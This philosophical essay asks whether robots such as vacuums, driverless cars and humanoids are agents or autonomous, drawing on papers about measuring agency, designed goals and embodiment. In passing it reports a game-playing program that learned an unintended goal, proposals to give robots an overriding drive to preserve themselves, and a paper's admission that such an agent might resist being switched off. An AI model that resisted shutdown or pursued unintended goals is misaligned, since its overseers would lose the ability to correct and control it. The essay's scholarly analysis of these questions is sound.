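A probability of 0.5 that something is an agent usually expresses doubt about whether it is one, not the degree to which it is one. In the vacuum example, an observer who began at about 0.09 would reach 0.5 after four moves and more than 0.99 after twelve. The probability rises because the observer learns more about the vacuum, even though the vacuum is no more of an agent than it was at the start.

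Unlike the probability that a system is an agent, a degree of agency need not approach 0 or its maximum as observations accumulate. If the vacuum chooses the dustier of two directions nine times out of ten in the long run, its MEG is about 0.37 per move, and further observation only makes the estimate more reliable. Showing that robots are agents to an intermediate degree therefore requires a measure like MEG, because an intermediate probability would not establish it.

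The thermostat is a harder case because watching it for longer may never break the tie. If agency depends on what happens inside a system, the tie only reflects our uncertainty, and opening the thermostat might resolve it. But if being an agent just means being best described as one, there may be nothing more to find out. The thermostat would then be a borderline case, but that would not make it a third kind of thing.

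### Abel and colleagues on reference frames

All these tests require somebody to choose the hypotheses, the variables or the goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices, which they call a reference frame. Using a definition based largely on one by Barandiaran and colleagues, they say that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice.

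- **Boundary.** When a person uses a stick to feel their way, the stick could be part of the person or part of their surroundings. With learning software, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy for the "agent" can change as a result.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues' method tells such cases apart using a causal model. As they acknowledge, which variables count as decisions depends on which ones the model includes.
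- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves just as it would if that were its goal. In fact, *any* behaviour is optimal for a system that values all outcomes equally. Some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **Adaptation.** A robot that turns left at walls and right at sofas responds to its surroundings, but it also follows one unchanging rule. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count, much as it did for Floridi and Sanders.

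If Abel and colleagues are right, whether a robot vacuum is an agent depends on the frame of reference, just as a train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the train or the ground. The claim that robots stand between instruments and agents would then be incomplete unless it specified a frame. A vacuum could be an agent in one frame and not in another without being halfway between instrument and agent in either.

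Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical so far, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose a frame. They show that someone has to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good.

### Whether this makes agency arbitrary

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose three classes of system instead. Class I systems only react, Class II systems also have internal states but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in that class is not enough.

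This rules out thermostats, but the result may still depend on the choice of frame. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A robot vacuum that updates its map raises the same problem, since one can call the change either a new rule or a new internal state.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), by contrast, argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure like MEG reveals how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that goals can always be made more specific. A mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now but not later. They also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers that examined the networks' raw settings could not identify which task each had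 learned. That may only mean that goals are hard to detect from raw settings.

Experiments can answer some of these questions about goals. An experimenter could test whether a vacuum follows dust or the signal from its dust sensor by feeding it a false signal over a clean patch of floor. If it keeps returning there, it follows the signal. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that finer distinctions will always remain, but an experimenter can learn something true about the vacuum without settling them all.

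Agency can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on the frame of reference, but choosing the ground as the frame fixes the speed. Likewise, once Kenton and colleagues have chosen their variables, the thermostat fails their test whatever anyone thinks of it. The comparison is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has yet supplied such rules for agency.

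Some frames are also plainly worse than others. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that treating a system as indifferent between all outcomes produces no informative predictions, though it produces no false ones. They therefore count a system as a "non-trivial" agent only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that if explaining a system as an agent is useful, this is at least good evidence that it really is one.

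Jørgensen and colleagues also show that two frames can both be right about the same system. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is trying to get the most reward, but together they behave as if they were. A description of the whole as one agent has to match what happens when someone intervenes on the parts, so it is not arbitrary. The humanoid that fetched the medicine, with its language model and ready-made skills, could similarly be a single agent at the level of errands even if some of its parts are only devices.

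## Autonomy: working unaided and having goals of one's own

Even if the humanoid that fetched somebody's medicine is a single agent at the level of errands, a person decided that the medicine was worth fetching. The robot worked out where to go and which drawer to open. An engineer would call it autonomous because it needed no help on the way, but a philosopher might disagree because it had no say in what to do. They can both be right because they use the word in different senses. The engineer means operational autonomy, which is doing a task without human help during the task. The philosopher means personal autonomy, which is governing oneself by one's own goals and values.

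### Working without help

In a 2005 paper on robotics and philosophy, Pim Haselager drew together engineers' uses of the word "autonomy". According to the blog post *Autonomy* (2007), an autonomous system in this sense works under all reasonable conditions without turning to a designer, operator or controller, and copes with unpredictable events. The last condition matters because managing alone is fairly easy when nothing unexpected happens. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, gives the example of assembly-line robots, which do delicate work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings. A driverless car, by contrast, has to deal with whatever is on the road.

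SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must always watch the road. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human driver within certain areas or conditions, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's robotaxis are at level 4, even though remote staff sometimes help them.

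These levels do not cover who chooses the destination. A level 5 car would still go to the airport because a passenger wanted to go there. SAE advises against calling cars "autonomous", partly because a car that obeys its users does not govern itself. Conversely, someone who needs help eating and dressing may still be entirely in charge of their own life.

Formosa and colleagues nevertheless put both sorts of autonomy on one spectrum. It starts with machine autonomy, which a driverless car has and a remote-controlled car lacks, and ends with the self-government of some mature adults. A single spectrum seems misleading, because a car could go from level 2 to level 5 without getting any closer to choosing its own goals.

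### Governing oneself

The best-known account of self-government comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished in 1971 between wanting something and wanting to have a certain want, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagined two people addicted to the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on the desire to abstain, so when this person gives in, the craving feels like an outside force. The other takes the drug without caring which desire they act on. Frankfurt called the second person a "wanton", and thought that animals and very young children were wantons too. A guide dog may badly want the bread in the garden, but it presumably doesn't care whether it has that desire.

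Second-order desires may not be enough, because they can also come from outside. A woman whose family brought her up to obey her husband may want to obey him, and also want to be the sort of wife who wants to. For cases like this, Formosa and colleagues use two sets of conditions common in recent theories of personal autonomy.

- **Authenticity.** The values and desires a person acts on are genuinely their own, rather than the product of manipulation, oppression or other undue influence.
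- **Competency.** The person has the skills and attitudes that self-government takes, such as the ability to examine their values and adopt new ends, and enough self-respect to think themselves entitled to do so.

They also require a decent range of options. Their example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a man stuck in a pit who hardly directs his own life because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

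Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems fail both sets of conditions. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since training imposes "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison is stronger for the inability to revise values than for their imposition, because oppression distorts values that a person would otherwise have formed more freely, while an untrained network has no values to distort.

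Dogs and toddlers also fail the competency condition, so failing it is no reason to put robots in a category of their own.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Computer scientists proposed their own middle position in the 1990s. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts everything into three nested classes. An *object* is anything with features and a set of things it can do. An *agent* is an object that serves at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about. An *autonomous agent* is an agent that also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate new goals. For example, the motivation of greed may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

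They need the third class to stop a regress. If one agent gets its goal from a second, and the second from a third, some agent at the start of the chain must have produced a goal by itself. In simplified notation, what the two sorts of agent do next depends on the following:

Agent: actions = f(goals, perceptions, environment)

Autonomous agent: actions = g(motivations, goals, perceptions, environment)

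As long as the motivations stay fixed, g works just like some f, so an observer who watches a robot carry out one task cannot tell whether the goal came from the robot's motivations or its owner.

Luck and d'Inverno use the word "agent" so broadly that it covers things most people would call instruments. A cup is an agent while it stores somebody's coffee, and a rock is one while a camper knocks in tent pegs with it. When nobody has a use for the cup, it goes back to being an object. They imagine a waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table and has to work out whether anyone is still using it before clearing it away.

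The five test cases fit into the scheme as follows.

| Case | Whose goals it serves | Motivations of its own | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Those of whoever set it | None | Agent |
| Robot vacuum | Its owner's | None, unless a drive to recharge counts | Agent, possibly autonomous |
| Driverless car | The passenger's or the company's | None, with the same doubt about recharging | Agent, possibly autonomous |
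| Guide dog | Its handler's and its own | Hunger, fear and others | Autonomous agent |
| Humanoid with a learned model | Those of whoever instructs it | None, unless it has lasting preferences that produce new tasks | Agent, possibly autonomous |

The doubtful entries reflect an example in the paper, a factory robot that fits tyres to cars. Of its three motivations, achievement amounts to fitting tyres, hunger to keeping its power up, and self-preservation to avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it stops fitting tyres and adopts the goal of recharging. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

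But somebody also gave the robot its motivations, so its goals still come from someone else. Its "achievement" is just the factory's wish for finished cars under another name. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation, unlike a goal, is not a describable state of affairs, but "the battery is at least 20% full" describes one. If their factory robot counts as autonomous, so does nearly any machine with two jobs and a rule for switching between them.

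The middle class doesn't lie between instruments and agents either, because it contains every instrument in use. The classes are also nested, so the guide dog belongs to both the top class and the middle one. And Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing, so on their account a robot can't be partly autonomous.

### The argument from designed goals

Sceptics about robots usually press the question of where the motivations came from. Their argument has two premises.

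1. People determine all of a robot's goals, by designing it, training it or giving it instructions.
2. If others determine all of a system's goals, then the goals are theirs and not the system's.
3. Therefore, a robot has no goals of its own and only pursues ours.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts something like the first premise, treating advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines a version on which agency can be derived, as the meaning of a shopping list is. On that version, what a Mars rover does is only an extension of what its makers do, even when it surprises them.

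The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that we perceive and think in order to pick out some part of the world, so a mental state is a task with a goal. If so, a system with no goals of its own has no mental states, and the question of whether it is conscious doesn't arise. Cochrane thinks that AI agents, though complex, are like a thermostat, which regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. His view that mental states are tasks is open to doubt, since hearing a sudden bang doesn't seem to be a task, but his claim that AI agents have no goals of their own doesn't depend on it.

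### Evolution, upbringing and implanted values

Dennett pointed out that natural selection shaped human goals, but nobody infers that thirst is natural selection's goal. A defender of premise 2 can reply that natural selection doesn't want anything, whereas somebody wants a clean floor. The defender should then restate the premise to say that a goal belongs to someone else if that person gave it to the system for their own purposes.

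Upbringing is a problem for this version. Two parents who want a doctor in the family might steer their daughter towards medicine from the age of three, until she loves it. Their purpose explains her goal, but the goal is now hers, and she would keep it if they changed their minds. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who had argued in 1981 that computers cannot act, later came to a related conclusion. According to Berkich, she held that being made for a purpose does not make an artefact a defective kind of thing.

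Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, examines what he has been fighting for, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot changing like this, for example by getting bored with factory work and taking up mathematics. The son's case suggests that a goal's origin matters less than whether its owner can reconsider it.

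If so, engineers could try to build a robot that reconsiders its goals. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this response, because engineers tend to answer any list of missing capacities by promising them in the next model. So for the sake of argument they grant robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values and keep the best-supported ones. They still doubt that such a robot would be autonomous, because of how it got those capacities.

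They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagined two professors. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is equally talented but, after thinking carefully about her life, prefers a more varied one. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's values and install copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and endorses her new values on reflection. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their relevant states of mind are the same. Both pass Frankfurt's test, since they have the desires they want to have.

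The judgement about Beth is convincing, but it may not carry over to robots. The dean wronged Beth by overriding values that she had worked out for herself, and a new robot has no earlier values to override. It is more like a small child, who acquires its first values before it can assess them. Perhaps the difference is that a child gradually takes part in the process, while engineers install finished values. That would be a good reason to deny autonomy to a robot whose values were fixed at the factory, but a weaker one if the robot had spent ten years revising its values in the light of what happened to it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, conclude that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility needs. The Beth case seems to support only the narrower conclusion that products engineered to have fixed values cannot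 have it.

### Goals that nobody intended

The first premise has exceptions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right. If the program had a goal at all, it was apparently to reach the end of the level, which nobody had asked for. Similarly, a robot vacuum trained in rooms where the dust was dark could learn to seek dark patches, and later spend its time on a black rug.

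Cochrane grants that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says that these are meaningless apart from the human aims behind them. A footballer who runs past a defender, for example, is trying to do something only because of the larger aim of scoring. This account fits a humanoid that decides to move a chair to reach a drawer. It fits the program in the video game less well, because running past the coin does nothing for its trainers' aim, so it would be false to say that the program "pursues our goal" there.

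It doesn't follow that the goal is the program's *own*. Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that do not match their makers' wishes. The sense in which an unwanted goal is "imposed" needs explaining, but a misprinted map also departs from its author's intention, and that doesn't make the map an author. Similarly, nobody else intended the craving of Frankfurt's reluctant addict, yet he doesn't regard it as his own. So Dung's higher level of autonomy, on which a system can acquire goals its designer did not intend, describes how far designers control a system and leaves open whether those goals are the system's own.

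### Whether a robot could replace its goals

Totschnig uses "full autonomy" to mean what Immanuel Kant called giving oneself the law, that is, deciding for oneself what to pursue. He argues that an AI system could have it in principle, but does not claim that anyone could build such a system yet.

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought instead that a rational agent would keep its final goal, because it judges every option by that goal, and giving the goal up would make it less likely to be achieved. A robot that ultimately cared only about tidy rooms would have no reason to stop caring about them.

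Totschnig replies that an agent's goals are not separate from its understanding of the world. A very powerful system told to make as many paper clips as possible, for example, has to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left to clip, and its answer may change as it learns. A system with a general understanding of the world would also know that goals need justification, and on Totschnig's view it would drop a goal if it found none.

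The point about paper clips is right, but it shows only that a system may interpret an order in a surprising way, as employees sometimes do. The point about justification depends on the assumption that finding a goal unjustified would move the system to abandon it. A historian can understand exactly what honour required of a duellist without wanting to fight a duel, and a robot might understand human reasons in the same detached way. Totschnig's opponents describe an agent with a single final goal by which it judges everything else. Few people have such a goal, and a network trained on thousands of different tasks may not have one either.

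He excluded driverless cars because they learn nothing beyond road traffic, so their goal has no chance to shift. That reason no longer applies to every robot. The general-purpose model that directed the humanoid in the kitchen can discuss at length whether tidying is worth doing, though it is much less clear that the discussion would ever lead the robot to stop tidying.

### Owning a goal without choosing it

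Choosing one's goals must be too strict a test of owning them. The guide dog didn't choose to get hungry and can't decide to stop, yet its hunger is its own if anything is. Haselager proposed a weaker test, partly to give roboticists and philosophers something they could discuss together. *Autonomy* summarizes it as the view that a system owns a goal if the goal matters to the system's own success or failure. Such goals arise when the body and the control system work together to keep the whole system stable. A robot that regulates its energy level is to some extent pursuing a goal of its own, even though it isn't free to ignore that goal.

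This account explains the difference between the vacuum and the dog or the doctor's daughter better than the argument from designed goals does, and it doesn't exclude machines in advance. But a vacuum that returns to its dock is a doubtful example, because a month with a flat battery does it no harm. Only its owner loses anything, because the floor stays dirty. Cochrane also traces goals to the way living things constantly rebuild their own bodies, so both accounts depend on whether a machine can have anything at stake in keeping itself going.

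### Acting alone for someone else

A robot can work unaided towards someone else's goals, as people and animals often do. A courier decides how to get across town but not which parcels to deliver, and a guide dog finds a way round roadworks to a destination its handler has chosen. The law already has rules for such cases. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct counts as that of the people they act for, partly under the doctrine that makes employers answerable for their employees. Köhler, writing about responsibility for what AI systems do, similarly suggests looking at how people use certain kinds of agents as instruments.

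The position is therefore a role that people and animals move in and out of. The courier delivers parcels for the company's ends but took the job for the wages, and can resign. The soldier goes home on leave. The dog comes out of its harness and looks for bread. Each of them has other goals, and the courier cares about other people's parcels only because of those goals. The philosopher John Sullins compares robots with dogs to argue that some robots could be moral agents, and Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, disputes the comparison. Whether or not the comparison holds for moral agency, it fails for roles, because a humanoid with no instructions normally has no other goals to pursue.

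That makes the role permanent for today's robots, but a permanent role still isn't a middle position. A good robot resembles the soldier in doing the work unaided and, if the sceptics are right, the hammer in having no goals apart from its user's. Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and sees "tiny hints" of this already, but also thinks people could keep making them more powerful without letting that happen.

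## Embodiment: what a body adds

A guide dog will die if it stops eating, while a robot vacuum that stops charging only stops running. The dog's body gives it something to lose, which may be why its goals are its own. Under Premise 4 of the argument for a category in between, by contrast, having a body makes a robot more than an instrument. Whether that is true depends on what counts as having a body, and researchers use the word "embodiment" in at least six senses.

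### Six senses of embodiment

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) begins with the loosest of six senses of embodiment, "structural coupling", in which a system and its surroundings can each change the other's state. A granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra is embodied in this sense because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of air. The table applies all six senses to the five test cases and a few other things.

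| Sense | What it requires | What has it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its surroundings affect each other | All five test cases, a chatbot and a rock |
| Historical | Past dealings with its surroundings have shaped the system | The guide dog, robots that learned from their own attempts, and some software |
| Physical | A material body or, on a stricter version, one with sensors and motors | All five test cases and, on the looser version, a rock |
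| Organism-like | A body with some of the form or senses of a living one | The guide dog and the humanoid |
| Living | A body that produces and maintains itself | Only the guide dog |
| Social | Postures, gestures and expressions that play a part in dealing with others | The guide dog and perhaps the humanoid |

Structural coupling and plain physical embodiment cannot support premise 4, because a rock has both. Requiring sensors and motors excludes the rock but admits the thermostat, which was supposed to be at the lower end of the order. In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. Riegler instead counts a system as embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. But a computer program can meet that condition, and a robot vacuum that only follows factory rules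 does not, so this definition depends on learning rather than on having a body.

An organism-like body can be useful. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot built to study how crickets find one another by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing made it respond more to some sound frequencies than others, which left its program with less processing to do. But a good shape helps a thing do a job whether the job is its own or somebody else's. A well-shaped handle, for example, makes a hammer easier to swing.

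### The lived body

Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live through it, distinguish the body as a physical object from the living body that a person experiences from within. Edmund Husserl called the first *Körper* and the second *Leib*. Your hand is an object that a doctor can X-ray, but it is also what you reach for a cup with, usually without thinking about it. Corti argues in *Robot as embodied agent?* that robots have bodies only as physical objects.

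Corti supports this with an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. An experienced organist can be ready to perform on an unfamiliar organ, with more or fewer keyboards and the stops in different places, after an hour's practice. An hour is too short to learn a new movement for every key, so the organist must already have a general grasp of how to move at an organ. Corti says that a service robot, by contrast, has to go through a new phase of trial and error in every house.

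That contrast is weaker than it was. Figure's humanoid did housework in homes new to it, although it often failed. But better housework would not show that the robot has a lived body, meaning a body that somebody experiences. Whether a robot experiences anything is a separate question from whether it acts, unless agency requires experience. If agency does require experience, premise 4 is doubtful, because the robot's body is then not the kind that agency requires.

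### Norms that come from staying alive

Enactive theorists, who trace mind and agency to the way living things keep themselves going, give the strongest argument that bodies matter. Some of them call their view "deep embodiment", which *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* explains as the view that the body is essential to the mind, unlike a tool that one could separate from it.

1. An agent's activity can succeed or fail by a standard of the agent's own.
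2. Only a system that must act to go on existing has such a standard.
3. Living things are in this position and present robots are not.
4. Therefore, present robots are not agents.

A system is precarious if its continued existence depends on its own activity. A stone lasts as long as nothing breaks it, but a bacterium has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself to survive. Its activity can therefore go well or badly for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone is watching.

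*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turns this idea into three conditions. The first is *individuality*, which means that the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A bacterium does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The second is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system is a source of its interactions with its surroundings. The third is *normativity*, which means that the system regulates its activity by norms it generates itself.

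Individuality comes first because the other two conditions can only apply to an individual. An individual that meets only one of those two is not acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they are not guided by any norm of the person's own. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it by its own body's standard, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

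Asymmetry is the hardest to pin down. It cannot mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still flying somewhere. Statistics would not easily reveal it either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues start with two equations, given here in simplified notation, where S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings:

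dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Each state changes in a way that depends on both, which is just as true of the rock in the wind. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. An agent can at times change some of these conditions, p, through changes in its own state:

Δp = H(S)

A diver uses her muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, while someone who slips falls the same way without having used their muscles to bring it about. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often has to choose what counts as a background condition and what as a state, so this test for telling the two cases apart also depends on a frame of reference.

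Under their full definition, a system that can meet all three conditions is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and helps keep at least one other going, so that any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. The network also depends on its surroundings and adjusts its interactions with them in ways that help maintain it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on systems like this, which stay far from equilibrium.

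A robot vacuum clearly fails Barandiaran and colleagues' test for agency, because its wheels do nothing to keep its brushes in existence. A wheel left in a drawer will still be a wheel in ten years, whereas a dog's liver would not last a day outside the dog. The driverless car and the humanoid fail for the same reason. Learning by trial and error does not change this, because Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimize. They would therefore reject some of the robots that Butlin accepts.

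On this view, an ordinary robot's body contributes nothing to its agency. Arms, legs and cameras let the robot do more, but it does not have to do anything to keep them. The best argument that agency needs a body therefore counts against premise 4, at least for existing robots.

### Robots with something to lose

Engineers could try to build a robot that the argument does not apply to. A robot vacuum that recharges itself does not yet qualify, because a flat battery does not harm it.

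Suppose, though, that a company builds a vacuum whose map and learned skills vanish when its battery runs out, and keeps no copy. The vacuum's own activity then does preserve something that would otherwise be lost for good. But it would be surprising if leaving out a cheap memory chip turned an appliance into an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the wheels, brushes and casing still do nothing to sustain one another. This is a fair reply, but it means that being at risk of destruction and able to act to avoid it is not enough, because the robot's parts must also sustain one another.

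The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose a more thorough redesign in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They argue that an intelligent machine should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things do this through homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, energy and other bodily conditions within survivable limits. Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials and giving them a similar process. They expect such robots to have some equivalent of feelings and to work better in a range of environments. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the feelings would develop because the robot needs them to guide the behaviour that preserves it.

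A robot of this sort might have a soft skin that tears, sensors that register the damage and a program that makes it back away from knives. A vase is also easy to damage, and a thermostat also corrects departures from a set condition, but neither seems to have a stake in anything. Perhaps a stake arises when a system has both features, so that it regulates the conditions it depends on. That would be a real difference from today's robots, but the robot would still fall short of the enactive definition if its skin, motors and processor lasted for years without any help from one another. Self-repair would bring it closer, and Ziemke leaves open the possibility of future machines that produce and maintain themselves, for example out of self-repairing materials.

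If such a machine existed, step 3 would be false of it, and the argument would no longer exclude it from being an agent. The definition Barandiaran and colleagues give does not require carbon or cells. They say explicitly that life is not necessary for agency, though it is sufficient when the living system has to regulate its interactions.

### Whether norms have to come from survival

Step 2 is more doubtful. It relies on the idea that precariousness is the source of a system's norms, which seems to give norms to too many things. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in the air it needs, yet putting a glass over it does not seem to be bad *for the flame*. The flame is not an agent in any case, because it does not adjust how it interacts with the room, but its precariousness does not seem to have given it norms either. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn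 in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive theorists define value and normativity. There is room for ambiguity here, since "the flame needs oxygen" may mean only that the flame will go out without it.

Precariousness also seems to explain too little. Many salmon die after swimming upriver to spawn, and people on hunger strike risk death. Both can succeed or fail by a standard other than survival. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate such cases by allowing that a system may also act to maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities distinct from that of the organism.

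In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe failure as a lack of coordination among a system's own goals and ways of moving. They apply this account to a well-known mistake. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant will often reach there again even though it has just watched someone hide the toy elsewhere. The infant has gone wrong by its own standard, because its habit of reaching conflicts with its goal of getting the toy. It can fail in this way even when its survival is not at risk.

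This makes the theory more believable, but it weakens the case for a living body. A humanoid could in principle have habits that depend on one another and fade without practice. For example, folding towels might keep its grip accurate, and an accurate grip might lead it to fold more. Barandiaran and colleagues think that research on habits offers an opportunity to use robots to model agency in a strong sense. But a program that repairs other programs might also have habits that sustain one another, even without a body.

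### Mortality in a simulator

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) that exposing artificial agents to damage and death could make them more adaptable and more caring. In their reinforcement learning terms, an agent is *vulnerable* to the extent that changes to its sensors, motors or way of choosing actions make it more likely to reach a terminal state, where its actions no longer have any effect. It is *mortal* if its world contains such states and nobody resets it after it reaches one.

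They propose that a mortal agent should try to keep its options open, which they measure by "empowerment". In a simple world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in a given time. A robot that can reach four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A robot with a dead motor ends up in the same place whatever it tries, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that tries to remain empowered for a long time has a reason to avoid breaking things it cannot mend, including itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that it will often have a reason to protect others, because those others can help keep its options open.

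Some of the evidence Christov-Moore and colleagues cite suggests that care does not simply follow from vulnerability. In one experiment, two simulated agents each had to regulate their internal condition to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition did not help until the researchers made that condition count towards the agent's own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being switched off.

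The paper's conditions do not require a physical body, despite its title. It describes how to create them in a simulation, where a program can hide part of a camera's view to represent wear, weaken a motor as damage accumulates, and treat death as a state that no action can change. *Embodied AI as Science* similarly argues that many researchers overemphasize physical embodiment when they model cognition.

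Whether an artificial agent can die depends on whether anyone can restore it, which having a metal body does not determine. A researcher can restart a simulation, but a company can also restore a humanoid from a backup, as Bryson recommends. A simulated agent has more to lose than a humanoid whose learned settings are stored on a server if its own settings exist in only one place and the program erases them when its energy runs out.

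### The same controller in a simulator and a machine

There are more modest reasons to think a body contributes to agency. It lets a system change the world directly, gives it a single location, and exposes it to damage. Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an ’I’* that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the external world they inhabit. Miller thinks some AI models already meet this standard as low-level agents, and that a more capable body would allow a higher level of agency.

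To see what direct effects contribute, suppose that engineers run a humanoid robot's controller in a simulated kitchen and then in a real one, and that it receives the same camera images and touch signals in both. It chooses the same movements, and if somebody moves the medicine to another drawer, it changes its plan in the same way. But a person gets their medicine only in the real kitchen.

If a system's agency depends on how it selects its actions, the controller is equally an agent in the real kitchen and the simulated one. Suppose the engineers switch it from the real kitchen to the simulation halfway through, without changing its signals. It would be odd to say that an agent had vanished. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset who reaches for a cup that isn't there has still reached, but has failed to get a cup. In the same way, the controller in the simulation has still acted,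 but has failed to fetch the medicine.

The controllers may also differ in what their inner states are about. If training history determines this, a controller trained only in simulation might have states about simulated drawers rather than real ones. It would be no less of an agent, but its goals would concern different things. A body increases a controller's efficacy in the physical world, but efficacy is only one of Dung's five dimensions of agency, and a controller can score well on planning without it.

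Changing the controller while keeping the body gives the opposite result. When a person operates a humanoid remotely, the robot has the same hands, cameras and weight as before, and it can still open a drawer or break a cup. But the operator now decides whether to open the drawer, and the robot is the operator's instrument, much as a long pair of tongs would be. If the operator hands control back to the robot's own model, whatever agency the robot has returns, with no change to its body. A body with sensors and motors is therefore not enough to make a robot an agent.

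These examples treat the controller as a separable part, and a sceptic could say that this assumes the answer. But engineers routinely move a robot's controller between simulators and machines. Nobody can do the same with a dog's controller, and enactive theorists would say that it is inseparable from the dog's body. They may be right about dogs, but that only confirms that a robot is not tied to its body in the way that a dog is.

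### One model in a thousand bodies

A body also seems to make a robot one particular thing in one particular place. Arnold and Scheutz complicate this in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity* by distinguishing a type, which is a general pattern, from a token, which is a particular instance of it. The word "the" is one type with many tokens on this page. A household robot is one machine among many of the same model, but it also picks up scratches, memories and knowledge of how a particular person likes to be helped out of the bath. Its maker can then copy some of that knowledge to all the other robots.

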